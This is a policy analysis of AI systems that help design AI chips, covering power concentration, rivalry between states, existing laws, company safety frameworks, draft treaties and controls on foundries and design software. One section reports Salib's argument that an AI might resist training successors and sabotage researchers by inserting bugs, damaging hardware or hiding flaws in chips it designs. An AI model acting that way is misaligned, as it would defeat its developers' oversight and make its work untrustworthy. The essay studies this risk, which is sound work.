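Restricting hardware might concentrate power. Forethought reasons that whoever controls the scarce inputs controls the pace of AI progress. If software alone drives that progress, the scarce inputs are the best algorithms and the existing stock of chips. Most of those chips and most of the leading developers are in the United States. If the acceleration were large enough, one country, or even one company, could pull far ahead of the rest.

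If progress also depends on better chips, the leading company has to keep working with others. TSMC is in Taiwan, ASML is in the Netherlands, and South Korea and Japan have other important parts of the supply chain. These countries could withhold something the leading developers needed, even without directly controlling the AI systems. If progress also depends on building many more factories, countries with strong industries and permissive regulations, such as China and Saudi Arabia, would probably gain influence too.

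A limit on new chips could remove a check on the leading AI companies, because ASML and TSMC would have much less bargaining power if nobody were allowed to make better chips. Companies that already own many accelerators would also benefit, because no newer chips would make theirs obsolete.

Forethought expects the software loop to come first whether or not anyone restricts chips. A hardware limit would not cause the concentration of power that results from software, but it could prolong it by delaying the stage at which other countries matter more. If software alone took one company very far ahead, the contest might be over before any new chip was ready. The limit would do the most harm if software advanced moderately and then slowed down, because that is when rivals would have the best chance of using better chips to catch up.

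Spreading power more widely is not always safer either. Forethought thinks authoritarian governments might have an advantage in a race to build factories, and Bostrom worries about small, careless projects. With more participants, no single one can dominate, but safety then depends on all of them being careful.

### Rivalry between states

A government that slows its own chip industry may fear that a rival will not. If the situation is a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race. If it is a stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back as long as it trusts the other to do the same. Salib (2024) suggests in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that AI development may be a stag hunt, because everyone may lose if everyone builds dangerous AI.

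If Salib is right, governments need confidence in one another more than they need different goals. Limits on factories would help because a large factory is hard to hide, but limits on using AI to design chips would not help much, because each side could suspect the other of secretly breaking them.

Some critics also worry that research would move to countries with weaker rules. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* attributes related fears to Nora Belrose and Matthew Barnett, who think enforcing a long ban on AI progress would require something like a global police state. The essay replies that such fears have not come true with other technologies, and that regulating one industry does not stop progress in all others. Chips may be a harder case, since few regulated technologies have offered such large military and economic advantages. But a design team that moved abroad would still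 need one of the few advanced foundries to make its chip.

If only the United States restricted the use of AI to design AI chips, it could lose some of its influence. CNAS argues that the current chip shortage gives the United States more leverage, because other countries want the chips that American companies design. That leverage would shrink if American designs stopped improving while a rival's kept getting better. The change would be slow, because the rival would have to catch up in manufacturing as well as design.

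### What people would give up

Slower chip progress would make computing more expensive than it would otherwise be. CNAS warns that rising chip costs could already price out researchers. Many of them work on medicine, climate or AI safety, so a limit meant to reduce AI risk could also slow some safety research. Governments could partly offset this by reserving computing power for these fields.

More efficient chips would not necessarily reduce electricity use. If a chip did 1.5 times as much work per watt, a company that is short of power, as OpenAI is, would probably do 1.5 times as much work with the same electricity. If chip progress slowed, people would lose that extra computation and whatever benefits it would have brought. More efficient chips would save more electricity in devices such as phones and robots, where battery life matters and the amount of work doesn't grow to use up all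 the power.

A ban on AI chip design might hurt new chip companies the most. AI agents have let very small teams design chips such as Redwood. Nvidia has thousands of engineers who could continue without AI, but a startup with a dozen could not, so a ban would protect the largest companies from competition.

An exemption for small chips, or for chips that can't train large models, would spare most of these newcomers. It would not help a startup trying to compete with Nvidia in data centres, because a limit would be meant to slow the development of the chips that startup wants to make.

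Supporters of a limit can reply that a delay only postpones these benefits, whereas a catastrophe could end them permanently. Bostrom also suggested that hardware might already be good enough for many uses that help people communicate and make decisions. Kenzi Amodei doubts that anyone can judge this in advance. In the 1960s people probably thought they had plenty of computing power, and few could have predicted what later computers would make possible.

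### Would AI systems want better chips?

These arguments all assume that AI systems would help to improve AI if people let them. Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that capable systems might refuse, because the usual reasons for people to worry about building a more capable AI would also apply to an AI considering the same step. Salib uses words such as "fear" only as shorthand for how a goal-seeking system would act.

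Such a system could not be sure that its successor would share its goals, even if it trained the successor exactly as it had been trained itself. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests with keys. There were always more chests than keys during training, so the AI learned to collect every key. When the researchers then gave it twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it could not use. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one only during training. A successor trained on the same rewards might learn a different goal from the original system and compete with it for resources.

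Salib argues that an AI system would understand this danger before it could improve itself. Recognising the danger seems easier than improving AI, since most people can understand it but very few can do the research. Making a successor's goals match one's own seems harder still, so a system that could improve itself would hold back until it had solved that problem. Salib predicts that AI progress would level off for a time at about the human level, if the AI systems had any influence over it.

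*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, takes the opposite view, that "if AIs can improve themselves, they probably will," because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal. Salib accepts the reason but thinks the danger from a successor could outweigh the benefit.

Better chips largely avoid that danger, because a faster chip can run the same model without any change to its weights, so the model's goals should stay the same. Salib calls better hardware "a relatively limited and low-risk kind of self-improvement". In comments on a shorter version of the paper, one reader imagined being a mind running on a computer, and said they would happily accept faster processors and more memory but would be reluctant to alter their core algorithms. Salib agreed that a small increase in speed was less likely to change a system's goals.

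Very large increases might be different. Salib cites Bostrom's example of a simulated human brain running at enormous speed, which would struggle to deal with a world that seemed almost motionless and might come to want different things. Salib also points out that an AI trying to build better hardware might need a semiconductor factory, which people would have a good chance of noticing. This is more reassuring about an AI acting in secret than about the hardware loop, in which companies ask AI to design chips and pay a foundry to make them.

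The argument also depends on who decides what the new chip will run. A model that controlled the chip could use it to run faster, but the company that owns the chip might use it to train a replacement. A model that reasoned as Salib describes would then have the same motive to resist designing a training chip as to resist training its successor. Salib suggests that such systems might try to stop human researchers by adding bugs to their code or damaging their hardware. An AI could also hide a flaw in a chip it designs, so if Salib is right, companies have more reason to have someone other than that AI check the chip's circuits.

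Current models show little sign of such reluctance, since Claude writes most of the code Anthropic uses to develop later versions of Claude. Current models may not yet have the stable goals that Salib's argument requires. Specialised tools such as AlphaChip have no understanding of their own situation, so they would have no reason to hold back. Salib excludes such narrow systems from the argument, but warns that using them to improve AI is a serious danger.

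## What do existing laws, company commitments and proposals say?

Neither the main AI laws nor the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI mention AI that designs accelerators. Most of these rules would apply to such a system only if it were also a very large general-purpose model, and then mainly because of other dangers. The clearest exception is a draft treaty that would restrict research on better AI chips by people or AI. Elsewhere, the omission looks more like a side effect of writing rules about AI models than a decision to exclude hardware design.

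### The European Union's AI Act

The EU AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. The Act separately lists high-risk uses, such as hiring, policing and education, but chip design is not among them.

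The Act doesn't explicitly mention recursive self-improvement, an omission that two computer scientists at the University of Galway criticise in Stuff. Their other objection, that the Act deals only with people misusing AI, goes too far. One of its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles) gives models that copy themselves or train other models as an example of systemic risk. The code of practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the Act's duties, goes further. Its description of loss of control includes AI that creates or improves other AI on its own, and its list of capabilities for developers to consider includes automating AI research.

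A developer that follows the code therefore has to consider automated AI research, but the code leaves unclear whether this includes chip design. A developer could reasonably leave chip design out of its assessment, because a model that designs an accelerator improves the hardware rather than the AI that runs on it.

The Galway paper also proposes giving governments the right to inspect AI companies, because a model that was improving itself quickly could escape human control before its release. The same concern applies to chip design, because the Act's duties depend mainly on a company placing a model on the European market and may not cover an unreleased model that a company uses to design its own accelerators.

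### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 FLOP to train, and most of its requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk, and they must report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

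The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have done one of a few listed things, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. The list does not include speeding up AI research or improving hardware.

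However, a company's framework also has to deal with risks from its internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The law might apply to sabotage, such as a model hiding a flaw in a chip it was designing for its developer, but it would give the company no reason to pause if a model openly designed a much better chip.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are similar, and both take effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York will require developers with revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, and was the first state to pass such a requirement, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).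 These audits would help little with chip design if the developer's framework didn't mention it.

The size thresholds in these laws also exclude some of the systems closest to the hardware loop. Training a language model takes roughly six FLOP per parameter for each token of text. If Ricursive Intelligence's chip-design model, Ripple-65B, has 65 billion parameters, as its name suggests, the training needed to reach California's threshold would be:

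10^26 ÷ (6 × 65 × 10^9) ≈ 2.6 × 10^14 tokens

That is about 260 trillion tokens, far more than developers normally use for a model of this size. Reaching the European threshold would take about 26 trillion, which is more realistic.

Google's AlphaChip is not a general-purpose model, so none of these rules would apply to it. Verkor's Design Conductor runs on language models that other companies trained. Those companies have legal duties for their models, but they may not know that a customer is using one to design an accelerator.

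OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives some idea of how companies interpret the rules. OpenAI (2026) announced the document in May to explain how its practices meet California's law and the European code. Its risk tiers are cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Self-improvement has no tier of its own, although OpenAI tracks it separately in its internal safety framework. The company may consider it under loss of control, but the laws have not led it to make automated research a separate subject, let alone automated chip design.

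### Company thresholds for automated AI research

The companies' own frameworks deal with self-improvement more directly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) each describe a level of automated AI research at which the company would take extra precautions. All three are voluntary, and each company judges for itself whether it has reached that level.

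| Company | Threshold | What crossing it triggers | Does chip design count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or automated research doubles the pace of AI progress | Outside review of heavily redacted risk reports, and a delay in some circumstances | Unclear |
| Google, acceleration level | AI has substantially sped up AI progress | Stronger security, and a safety case before some uses | Probably, if the effect is large enough |
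| Google, automation level | AI could do the work of any Google research team that improves AI capabilities, at a similar cost | Google's highest listed security level, and a safety case before some uses | Unclear |
| OpenAI, High | AI helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Stronger security | Probably not |
| OpenAI, Critical | AI research is fully automated, or AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Only indirectly |

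Anthropic describes its threshold broadly, as AI that automates or dramatically accelerates the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. Chip research could fit this description, but Anthropic has not committed to testing AI's ability to do it. For now, the company evaluates only AI research, partly because AI is likely to be good at it and partly because it is easier to assess.

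Neither of Anthropic's two specific tests deals clearly with hardware. The first is whether AI could replace Anthropic's own research staff, so AI that replaced chip designers at Nvidia or another supplier would not count. The second is whether the pace of AI progress has doubled. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally rise threefold in a year, so effective compute rises ninefold. Doubling that pace would mean two ninefold rises in a year, or an 81-fold rise.

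Suppose AI-designed chips raised the growth in computing power from 3-fold to 27-fold, while algorithms improved at their usual 3-fold rate. Effective compute would rise 27 × 3 = 81-fold, enough to double the pace. But the test also requires that automated research or engineering could plausibly have caused much of the doubling, "as opposed to other factors", and Anthropic lists compute as one of those factors. Readers could therefore disagree about whether the threshold had been crossed, depending on whether they attributed the doubling to AI's automation of the engineering behind the chips or to compute.

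Anthropic clearly meant to exclude compute here, probably because a company could otherwise cross the threshold just by buying far more chips. It probably wasn't trying to exempt chip design. Clarifying that compute gains count when AI produced them would remove that exemption.

In July 2026, Anthropic also changed the threshold so that it would not be crossed if AI progress stayed constant or slowed, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. Chips are getting harder to improve, so AI might one day do most chip research while only maintaining the old pace. The hardware loop could then be nearly closed without crossing Anthropic's threshold.

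A doubling in the pace of AI progress is plausible, since METR's estimate for Anthropic was already about that high. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR's staff were judging well-specified tasks. The threshold concerns overall capability and also requires signs that progress will accelerate further.

Even if Anthropic decided that it had crossed the threshold, it would not necessarily pause. It has promised to delay development if it has a clear lead and can't make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It has also promised to delay if every competitor at the same level has strong safety measures and its own are weaker. Neither promise would apply if careless competitors were close behind, though Anthropic says it might still pause. It set these conditions because less careful developers could otherwise catch up.

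Google's acceleration level is the easiest of the thresholds to apply to hardware, because it depends on how much AI speeds up progress and not on the kind of work AI does. If Gemini designed TPUs that substantially accelerated AI progress, that would seem to count. The automation level is narrower, and it isn't obvious that Google's TPU designers belong to a research team "focused on improving AI capabilities", even though their work makes AI more capable in the long run.

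When a model crosses either level, Google requires a safety case before releasing it or using it for high-risk work inside the company. Google's examples of high-risk uses include automating machine-learning research but not designing chips. Google doesn't require a safety case for further development of the model, so researchers could keep improving it while others wrote the case. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critical review, welcomes parts of the latest version but objects that it still relies on the company's internal judgement, with little outside accountability.

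OpenAI has the most drastic response. It defines self-improvement as AI's ability to accelerate AI research, including by making itself more capable. Better chips accelerate research, so the definition could include them. However, the thresholds are about researchers and models. The lower one measures help for OpenAI's researchers, but chip engineers designed Jalapeño's circuits.

AI could cross the higher threshold if it produced an advance as large as the one from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 about every four weeks for several months. A new chip takes far longer than four weeks to manufacture, so chip design could not cause such an advance by itself. AI-designed chips might contribute once a company had installed them in large numbers, but by then the company would already have made its most important decisions about them.

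OpenAI's promise to halt is also vague. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* says that the framework never defines the safeguards that would allow work to resume. It adds that outside organisations tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks but not for self-improvement. If nobody outside OpenAI checks this threshold even for software, outsiders are unlikely to notice a gap in how it covers hardware.

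None of the three frameworks gives a reason for leaving out chip design. The companies wrote them mainly to decide when a model needs better security or is too dangerous to release. A chip isn't a model, and a thief couldn't use it in the same way, so the omission fits that purpose, but it makes the frameworks a poor guide to the hardware loop.

### Red lines and draft treaties

Several groups outside the companies have proposed firmer limits. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing agreed on red lines that AI should not cross. One is that AI should not improve itself, or create new systems at least as capable as itself, without human approval and assistance.

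An accelerator is not an AI system, so chip design falls outside the plain wording of the red line. Even a broad reading would probably permit current projects, because people approve and help with every design. The red line would matter more in a closed loop, where AI chose the goals for a new chip, designed it and then trained its own successor on it. Even then, training the successor would be the clearest violation.

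The campaign group ControlAI proposes a broader ban in *A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. It would prohibit AI systems that improve other AI systems, which would block much of the software loop. The prohibition does not clearly cover chip-design agents, which improve AI only indirectly. But the plan would also limit the computing power of training runs and data centres. A company could still use AI to design faster chips, but it would gain less from them because the limits would apply to the chips' combined performance.

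The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades, goes furthest. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require owners to keep larger groups of AI chips in monitored facilities. It would also restrict some research, including the design of faster or more efficient AI chips and improvements in how they are manufactured.

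This is the only one of these documents that clearly covers AI-designed accelerators. It does so deliberately, because better chips would undermine a treaty that relies on finding and counting chips. Sixteen Nvidia H100s running at about 40% of their maximum speed would need roughly five years to perform 10^24 FLOP. Sixteen chips ten times as fast would need about six months and would be just as easy to hide.

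The restriction would apply equally to human designers and AI agents. Nobody would have to decide how much AI help is too much, but the restriction would also ban most of the ordinary work of companies such as Nvidia. The treaty's supporters accept this because they think superintelligence could kill everyone. Someone who only wants to keep AI out of hardware design would find the restriction far too broad.

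### Anthropic's call for a coordinated slowdown

Anthropic's June 2026 essay, *When AI builds itself*, proposes preparing the option to slow or temporarily pause the most advanced AI development, but does not call for a slowdown now. Anthropic expects that it would take part if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It argues that a pause by one company would accomplish much less, because the main effect would be to change which company was ahead.

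A credible pause would need several well-funded developers in different countries to stop under the same conditions and check that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic cites the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as evidence that rivals can verify such agreements, but warns that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. It also notes that arms-control systems took decades to build, which may be more time than AI developers have.

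Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reported that Anthropic planned to discuss recursive self-improvement with lawmakers. It added that OpenAI had written in December 2025 that self-improvement could be dangerous if researchers did not share information about it.

Some critics questioned Anthropic's motives. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* notes that the essay appeared days after Anthropic confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, and not long after investors valued it at close to $1 trillion. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine he did not think the call was genuine and said there was "zero chance" of a slowdown. Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology accused the big AI companies of joining a "hype train".

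Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, was less dismissive and saw some marketing in the essay but also many sincere beliefs, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. Anthropic's financial interests are a good reason to check its figures, but they don't show that its argument for a verifiable pause is wrong. Giansiracusa's objection that rivals would never agree to a pause is more serious, because Anthropic itself says a pause without them would achieve little. Scientific American also criticises the lack of detail. For example, Anthropic says a pause needs a trigger but doesn't propose one.

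In the essay, Anthropic suggests that the pace of chip manufacturing could limit progress more than intelligence does, but it doesn't discuss AI designing the chips. This is probably because its evidence came mostly from its own software engineers and researchers. The omission could weaken a pause, because the hardware overhang would grow if AI companies stopped training large models while chip companies kept improving and selling accelerators.

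### Limits based on perplexity

Two OpenAI proposals from November 2026 were more specific. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, they argued that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains that companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards before each increase in capability.

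Such limits need a common measure of capability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. Developers calculate it from the model's loss:

loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the correct next token)

perplexity = e^loss

If a model always gave the correct next token a probability of one in eight, its loss would be about 2.08 and its perplexity would be 8, equivalent to choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both. Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would agree on limits based on this and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

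Limits based on perplexity have an advantage over limits based on computing power, because perplexity also reflects better algorithms. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who was unsure that perplexity was the right measure but thought it much better than computing power alone. The employee explained that much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

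Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He agreed that companies should share measures and published Anthropic's own loss figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) also wrote that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", but argued that loss would be a poor limit by itself.

His main objection is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

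Kaplan also warned that companies could change their training to make the loss look worse without making the model weaker. If the limit applied only to pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

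One advantage of a perplexity limit is that nobody would have to decide whether AI or people had designed a chip. If a company used an AI-designed chip to train a better model, the model's perplexity would fall, and the limit would apply however the company had achieved this. But the limit would apply late in the hardware loop, after the company had designed, made and installed the chip.

Perplexity would also fail to measure much of the benefit of better chips. With an efficient inference chip such as Jalapeño, OpenAI could run more AI researchers on the same electricity without changing their perplexity. Better inference chips can also speed up training, especially reinforcement learning, where a model has to generate many attempts at each problem before it can learn from them. Kaplan says the limit would not capture this stage of training.

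Besides loss, Kaplan wants companies to track overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He thinks these measures could work with Amodei's proposal that companies wait before using a new model to build its successors. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists that proposal as "A Speed Limit to Prevent Full RSI" (recursive self-improvement), one of Amodei's five principles for legislation.

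Of Kaplan's three additions, the measure of research speed comes closest to covering the hardware loop, but only if companies counted chip design as AI research, including design work at Nvidia, Broadcom and other suppliers. Otherwise, a company could wait the full period before letting a new model work on its successor, while a supplier used the same model to design the accelerator that would train the successor.

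## What restrictions are possible, and could they be enforced?

A rule on AI-designed accelerators would be easiest to enforce at the foundry, because very few companies can manufacture the most advanced chips. But a foundry can check only a chip's design, not who or what produced it, so a rule about the design process would have to rely on the designer's own records. Inspectors could much more easily confirm that a required review took place than prove that a company had not used AI.

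### Which designs a rule would cover

EDA tools have automated chip design for decades, so a ban on "automated design" would cover nearly every modern chip. Zang and colleagues sort automation into levels. At L1, programs solve fixed problems, such as turning RTL into a netlist, within limits that engineers set. At L2, which they date from about 2018, machine learning predicts results or tunes settings, but only as advice to the engineer. At L3, an agent divides up the work, writes scripts, runs the EDA tools and learns from their error reports, while a person monitors it.

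A regulator could draw the line between L2 and L3, where AI begins to act on its own suggestions. But these levels are a poor measure of how much a system contributes to the hardware loop. Zang and colleagues give the method behind AlphaChip as an example of L2, although Google has used it on several generations of TPU. An agent that only corrects syntax errors would be L3. A company could also make an L3 system look like L2 by having an engineer click "approve" after every step.

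Regulators could use other tests instead:

| Test | Main advantage | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| How autonomous the AI is | Addresses the concern directly | Companies can add approvals that mean nothing |
| What type of chip it designs | A foundry can measure the chip | Covers chips that people designed, too |
| How capable the AI model is | Developers already track training compute | Misses small, specialised models |
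| Whether the designer also trains frontier AI | Applies to a few well-known companies | Misses Nvidia, Broadcom and other suppliers |

The capability test would miss a lot of real work, including AlphaChip's layouts and the circuits that OpenAI improved with GPT-4o. The test based on the designer's business targets the companies best placed to use each new chip to train the next model, which could then help design the next chip. But these companies could avoid the test by paying a supplier to run the agents.

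The type of chip is the best starting point because it gives a rule a clear boundary. US export rules already estimate a chip's size in transistors:

transistor count ≈ transistors per square millimetre × area

Verkor's VerTQ circuit would measure 5.7 square millimetres. If the manufacturing process fits about 30 million transistors per square millimetre, VerTQ would have about 170 million. The export rules use a threshold of 30 billion, which would exempt VerTQ and most other small AI-designed circuits. For chips above the threshold, a second test could be whether an agent wrote or changed the design without a person approving each change.

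The second test would still be open to argument. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty avoids this problem only by restricting human designers as well.

### The main options

The options differ in whom they bind and at what point in a chip's life they apply:

| Option | Who must comply | What officials would measure | How a company could evade it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
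| Disclosure | Chip designers | AI's share of the work, and the length of each stage | Choose flattering definitions | Paperwork and lost trade secrets |
| Human approval before tape-out | Chip designers | A signed review | Sign without checking | Up to several months per chip |
| Limits on autonomous agents | Chip designers | Records of what agents did | Hide the agent, or buy circuits it designed | Slower design, especially at startups |
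| Licence conditions on EDA tools | EDA companies and their customers | Who uses the tools, and how | Use old copies, other tools or remote access | Lost sales, and more incentive to build rival tools |
| Foundry checks | Foundries and packaging companies | Manufacturing process, transistor count and customer | Order through a shell company | Delays to harmless chips |
| Limits on deployed compute | Data-centre owners | Total computing power | Divide it among sites or customers | Less computing for every purpose |
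| Rules with a trigger | Depends on the rule | Design times or chip performance | Change when the count starts | Small until the trigger |
| Monitoring only | Foundries, if they must supply data | Tape-outs and chip performance | Keep a project secret until tape-out | Small, but it stops nothing |

Disclosure would need fixed definitions, because AI's share of Google DeepMind's code changes was 91% or 12%, depending on how much human help the definition allowed. A better report would list who or what wrote each main part of the chip, how often engineers corrected the AI, and when work on the architecture, the RTL and the layout began and ended.

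Companies would object that these details are trade secrets. A regulator could collect them in confidence and publish only industry totals, but so few companies design large accelerators that even the totals might reveal one company's details.

Tape-out is a natural point for human approval, since the design is complete and the company has not yet paid for masks. The rule would have to state what the reviewer must check, because a signature alone does not show that the reviewer examined the design.

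Limits on autonomous agents would be harder to apply because companies such as Broadcom reuse circuits. An agent could design a multiplier for a phone chip, which the limits would allow, and an accelerator team could later copy it. To close this gap, a regulator would have to trace the origin of every circuit block in an accelerator.

A complete ban on agents could also make chips less reliable, because it would remove AI that looks for faults. An exemption for verification would help, but an agent that finds a fault will usually suggest a repair, and making the repair is design work. The rule could let agents test anything and suggest changes, but require an engineer to accept each change. Its effectiveness would then depend on how carefully engineers reviewed the changes.

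### How concentrated the supply chain is

Rules imposed directly on designers depend heavily on the designers' honesty. Governments could get more reliable information from the companies that every designer needs.

Manufacturing is the most useful of these points. TSMC had 75% of the foundry market in the third quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research. Samsung was second with 6.4% and China's SMIC was third. These shares include older and simpler chips, and TSMC's share of advanced accelerators is probably higher.

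TSMC has competitors at the leading edge. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung brought 2-nanometre chips to market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC. A rule that applied only to TSMC would therefore send some customers to Intel or Samsung. A rule covering all three companies would reach almost every company that wanted a leading-edge chip, but Taiwan, South Korea and the United States would all have to support it.

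Lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon, is even more concentrated. ASML is the only company that sells the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines that foundries use for the finest features. These machines can print any design, so ASML can't help distinguish chips designed by AI from chips designed by people. Export controls on its machines determine which countries can build a leading foundry.

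Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens dominate electronic design automation (EDA), the software used to design chips. Together they have more than 70% of China's EDA market, according to MLex's *US lifts China export curbs on Synopsys, Siemens, Cadence software* (2025). Their dominance makes EDA tools another possible point of control, which the United States briefly used in 2025.

### The 2025 restrictions on EDA tools

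In late May 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, sent letters to the three EDA companies. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025) explains that Cadence now needed a licence to supply EDA software or technology if anyone involved in the transaction was in China, or was a Chinese military user anywhere. BIS can impose a licence requirement on a company by writing to it, without first publishing a general rule.

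All three companies stopped selling to China and suspended access to technology for customers there (Caixin Global, 2025). Chinese and American officials discussed trade in London in early June, but the talks did not immediately end the restrictions, according to the research firm Trivium China (2025). On 2 July, BIS told Synopsys that it was withdrawing the letter the company had received on 29 May, ending restrictions that had lasted 34 days (Synopsys, 2025). Cadence also began restoring its customers' access (Export Compliance Daily, 2025).

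Tom's Hardware describes the reversal as an exchange for rare earths, which are metals used in magnets and electronics and supplied mainly by China. Trivium China thought the restrictions looked more like a negotiating tactic than a lasting policy, because keeping them would have been so disruptive for Chinese chip designers.

The episode shows that a government can cut off most of a country's supply of advanced EDA tools within days, but it is much weaker evidence on whether a government could keep up such a restriction for years. US controls on China are still part of trade bargaining. In November 2026, BIS extended its suspension of a rule that would apply export restrictions to companies at least half owned by restricted ones, according to DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026). Other countries would have little reason to follow a safety rule that a government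 could trade for metals.

The 2025 letters also avoided the hardest part of regulating AI design, because they depended on where a customer was, not how it used the tools. A licence condition for AI would have to distinguish an agent from an engineer. Both control EDA tools with scripts, and the commands don't show which of them wrote the script. Thousands of commands in one night might suggest an agent, but engineers have long run ordinary programs overnight to try many settings.

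Companies that sell chip design software could at least record how customers use it. Commercial tools normally need a software key to run, so a vendor could refuse to renew the key of a customer that broke the conditions of use. However, Cadence, one of these vendors, also sells AI design agents, so it would be policing the use of its own product. Designers could also switch to free, open-source tools, though these are less suitable for the most advanced chips.

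Remote access leaves another gap. The law firm Wiley's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), explains that BIS has traditionally not treated the use of software on an American server by someone abroad as an export, as long as the user can't download the software and doesn't receive a key or controlled technology. BIS narrowed this position in November 2026, mainly for computing power in data centres. A licence condition on EDA tools would therefore have to mention remote use explicitly.

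### The foundry rule

The United States has a longer-lasting control, a rule for foundries that it introduced because Chinese companies were using other firms to order chips from TSMC. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026), Huawei obtained millions of processor dies (the individual pieces of silicon) this way in 2023 and 2024, through a company called Sophgo. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* says the rule was meant to make foundries look more closely at such customers.

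The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2025 rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, explains why earlier guidance had failed. Foundries were supposed to be suspicious of any product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, but some chips with fewer transistors were powerful enough to need a licence. A customer could also order a die just below the limit and have another company combine it with others in one package.

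The rule therefore reversed the burden of proof. If a foundry makes a processor at 16/14 nanometres or below, BIS presumes that it is a data-centre accelerator and needs a licence. The January 2025 version gave companies three ways to overcome this presumption:

1. The designer is on BIS's approved list, or is an "authorised" designer based in Taiwan or one of a set of mostly allied countries.
2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and confirms that the package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors.
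3. An approved packaging company confirms the same thing.

For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The count covers every die in the package, so a designer can't avoid the limit by splitting a large chip into smaller dies.

The first approved list had 33 designers, including Nvidia, Broadcom and Google's parent company, but not OpenAI. For authorised designers, the foundry must report to BIS every three months, naming the designer, the products and the number sold. It must also complete a questionnaire about warning signs, such as a customer that seems to be paying too much or gives a freight company as the final destination.

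Authorised designers originally had until April 2026 to apply for the approved list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December 2026. It estimated that the extension would lead to 20 more approved designers and require 385 hours of paperwork, or about 19 hours each, which is very little for a company designing advanced chips.

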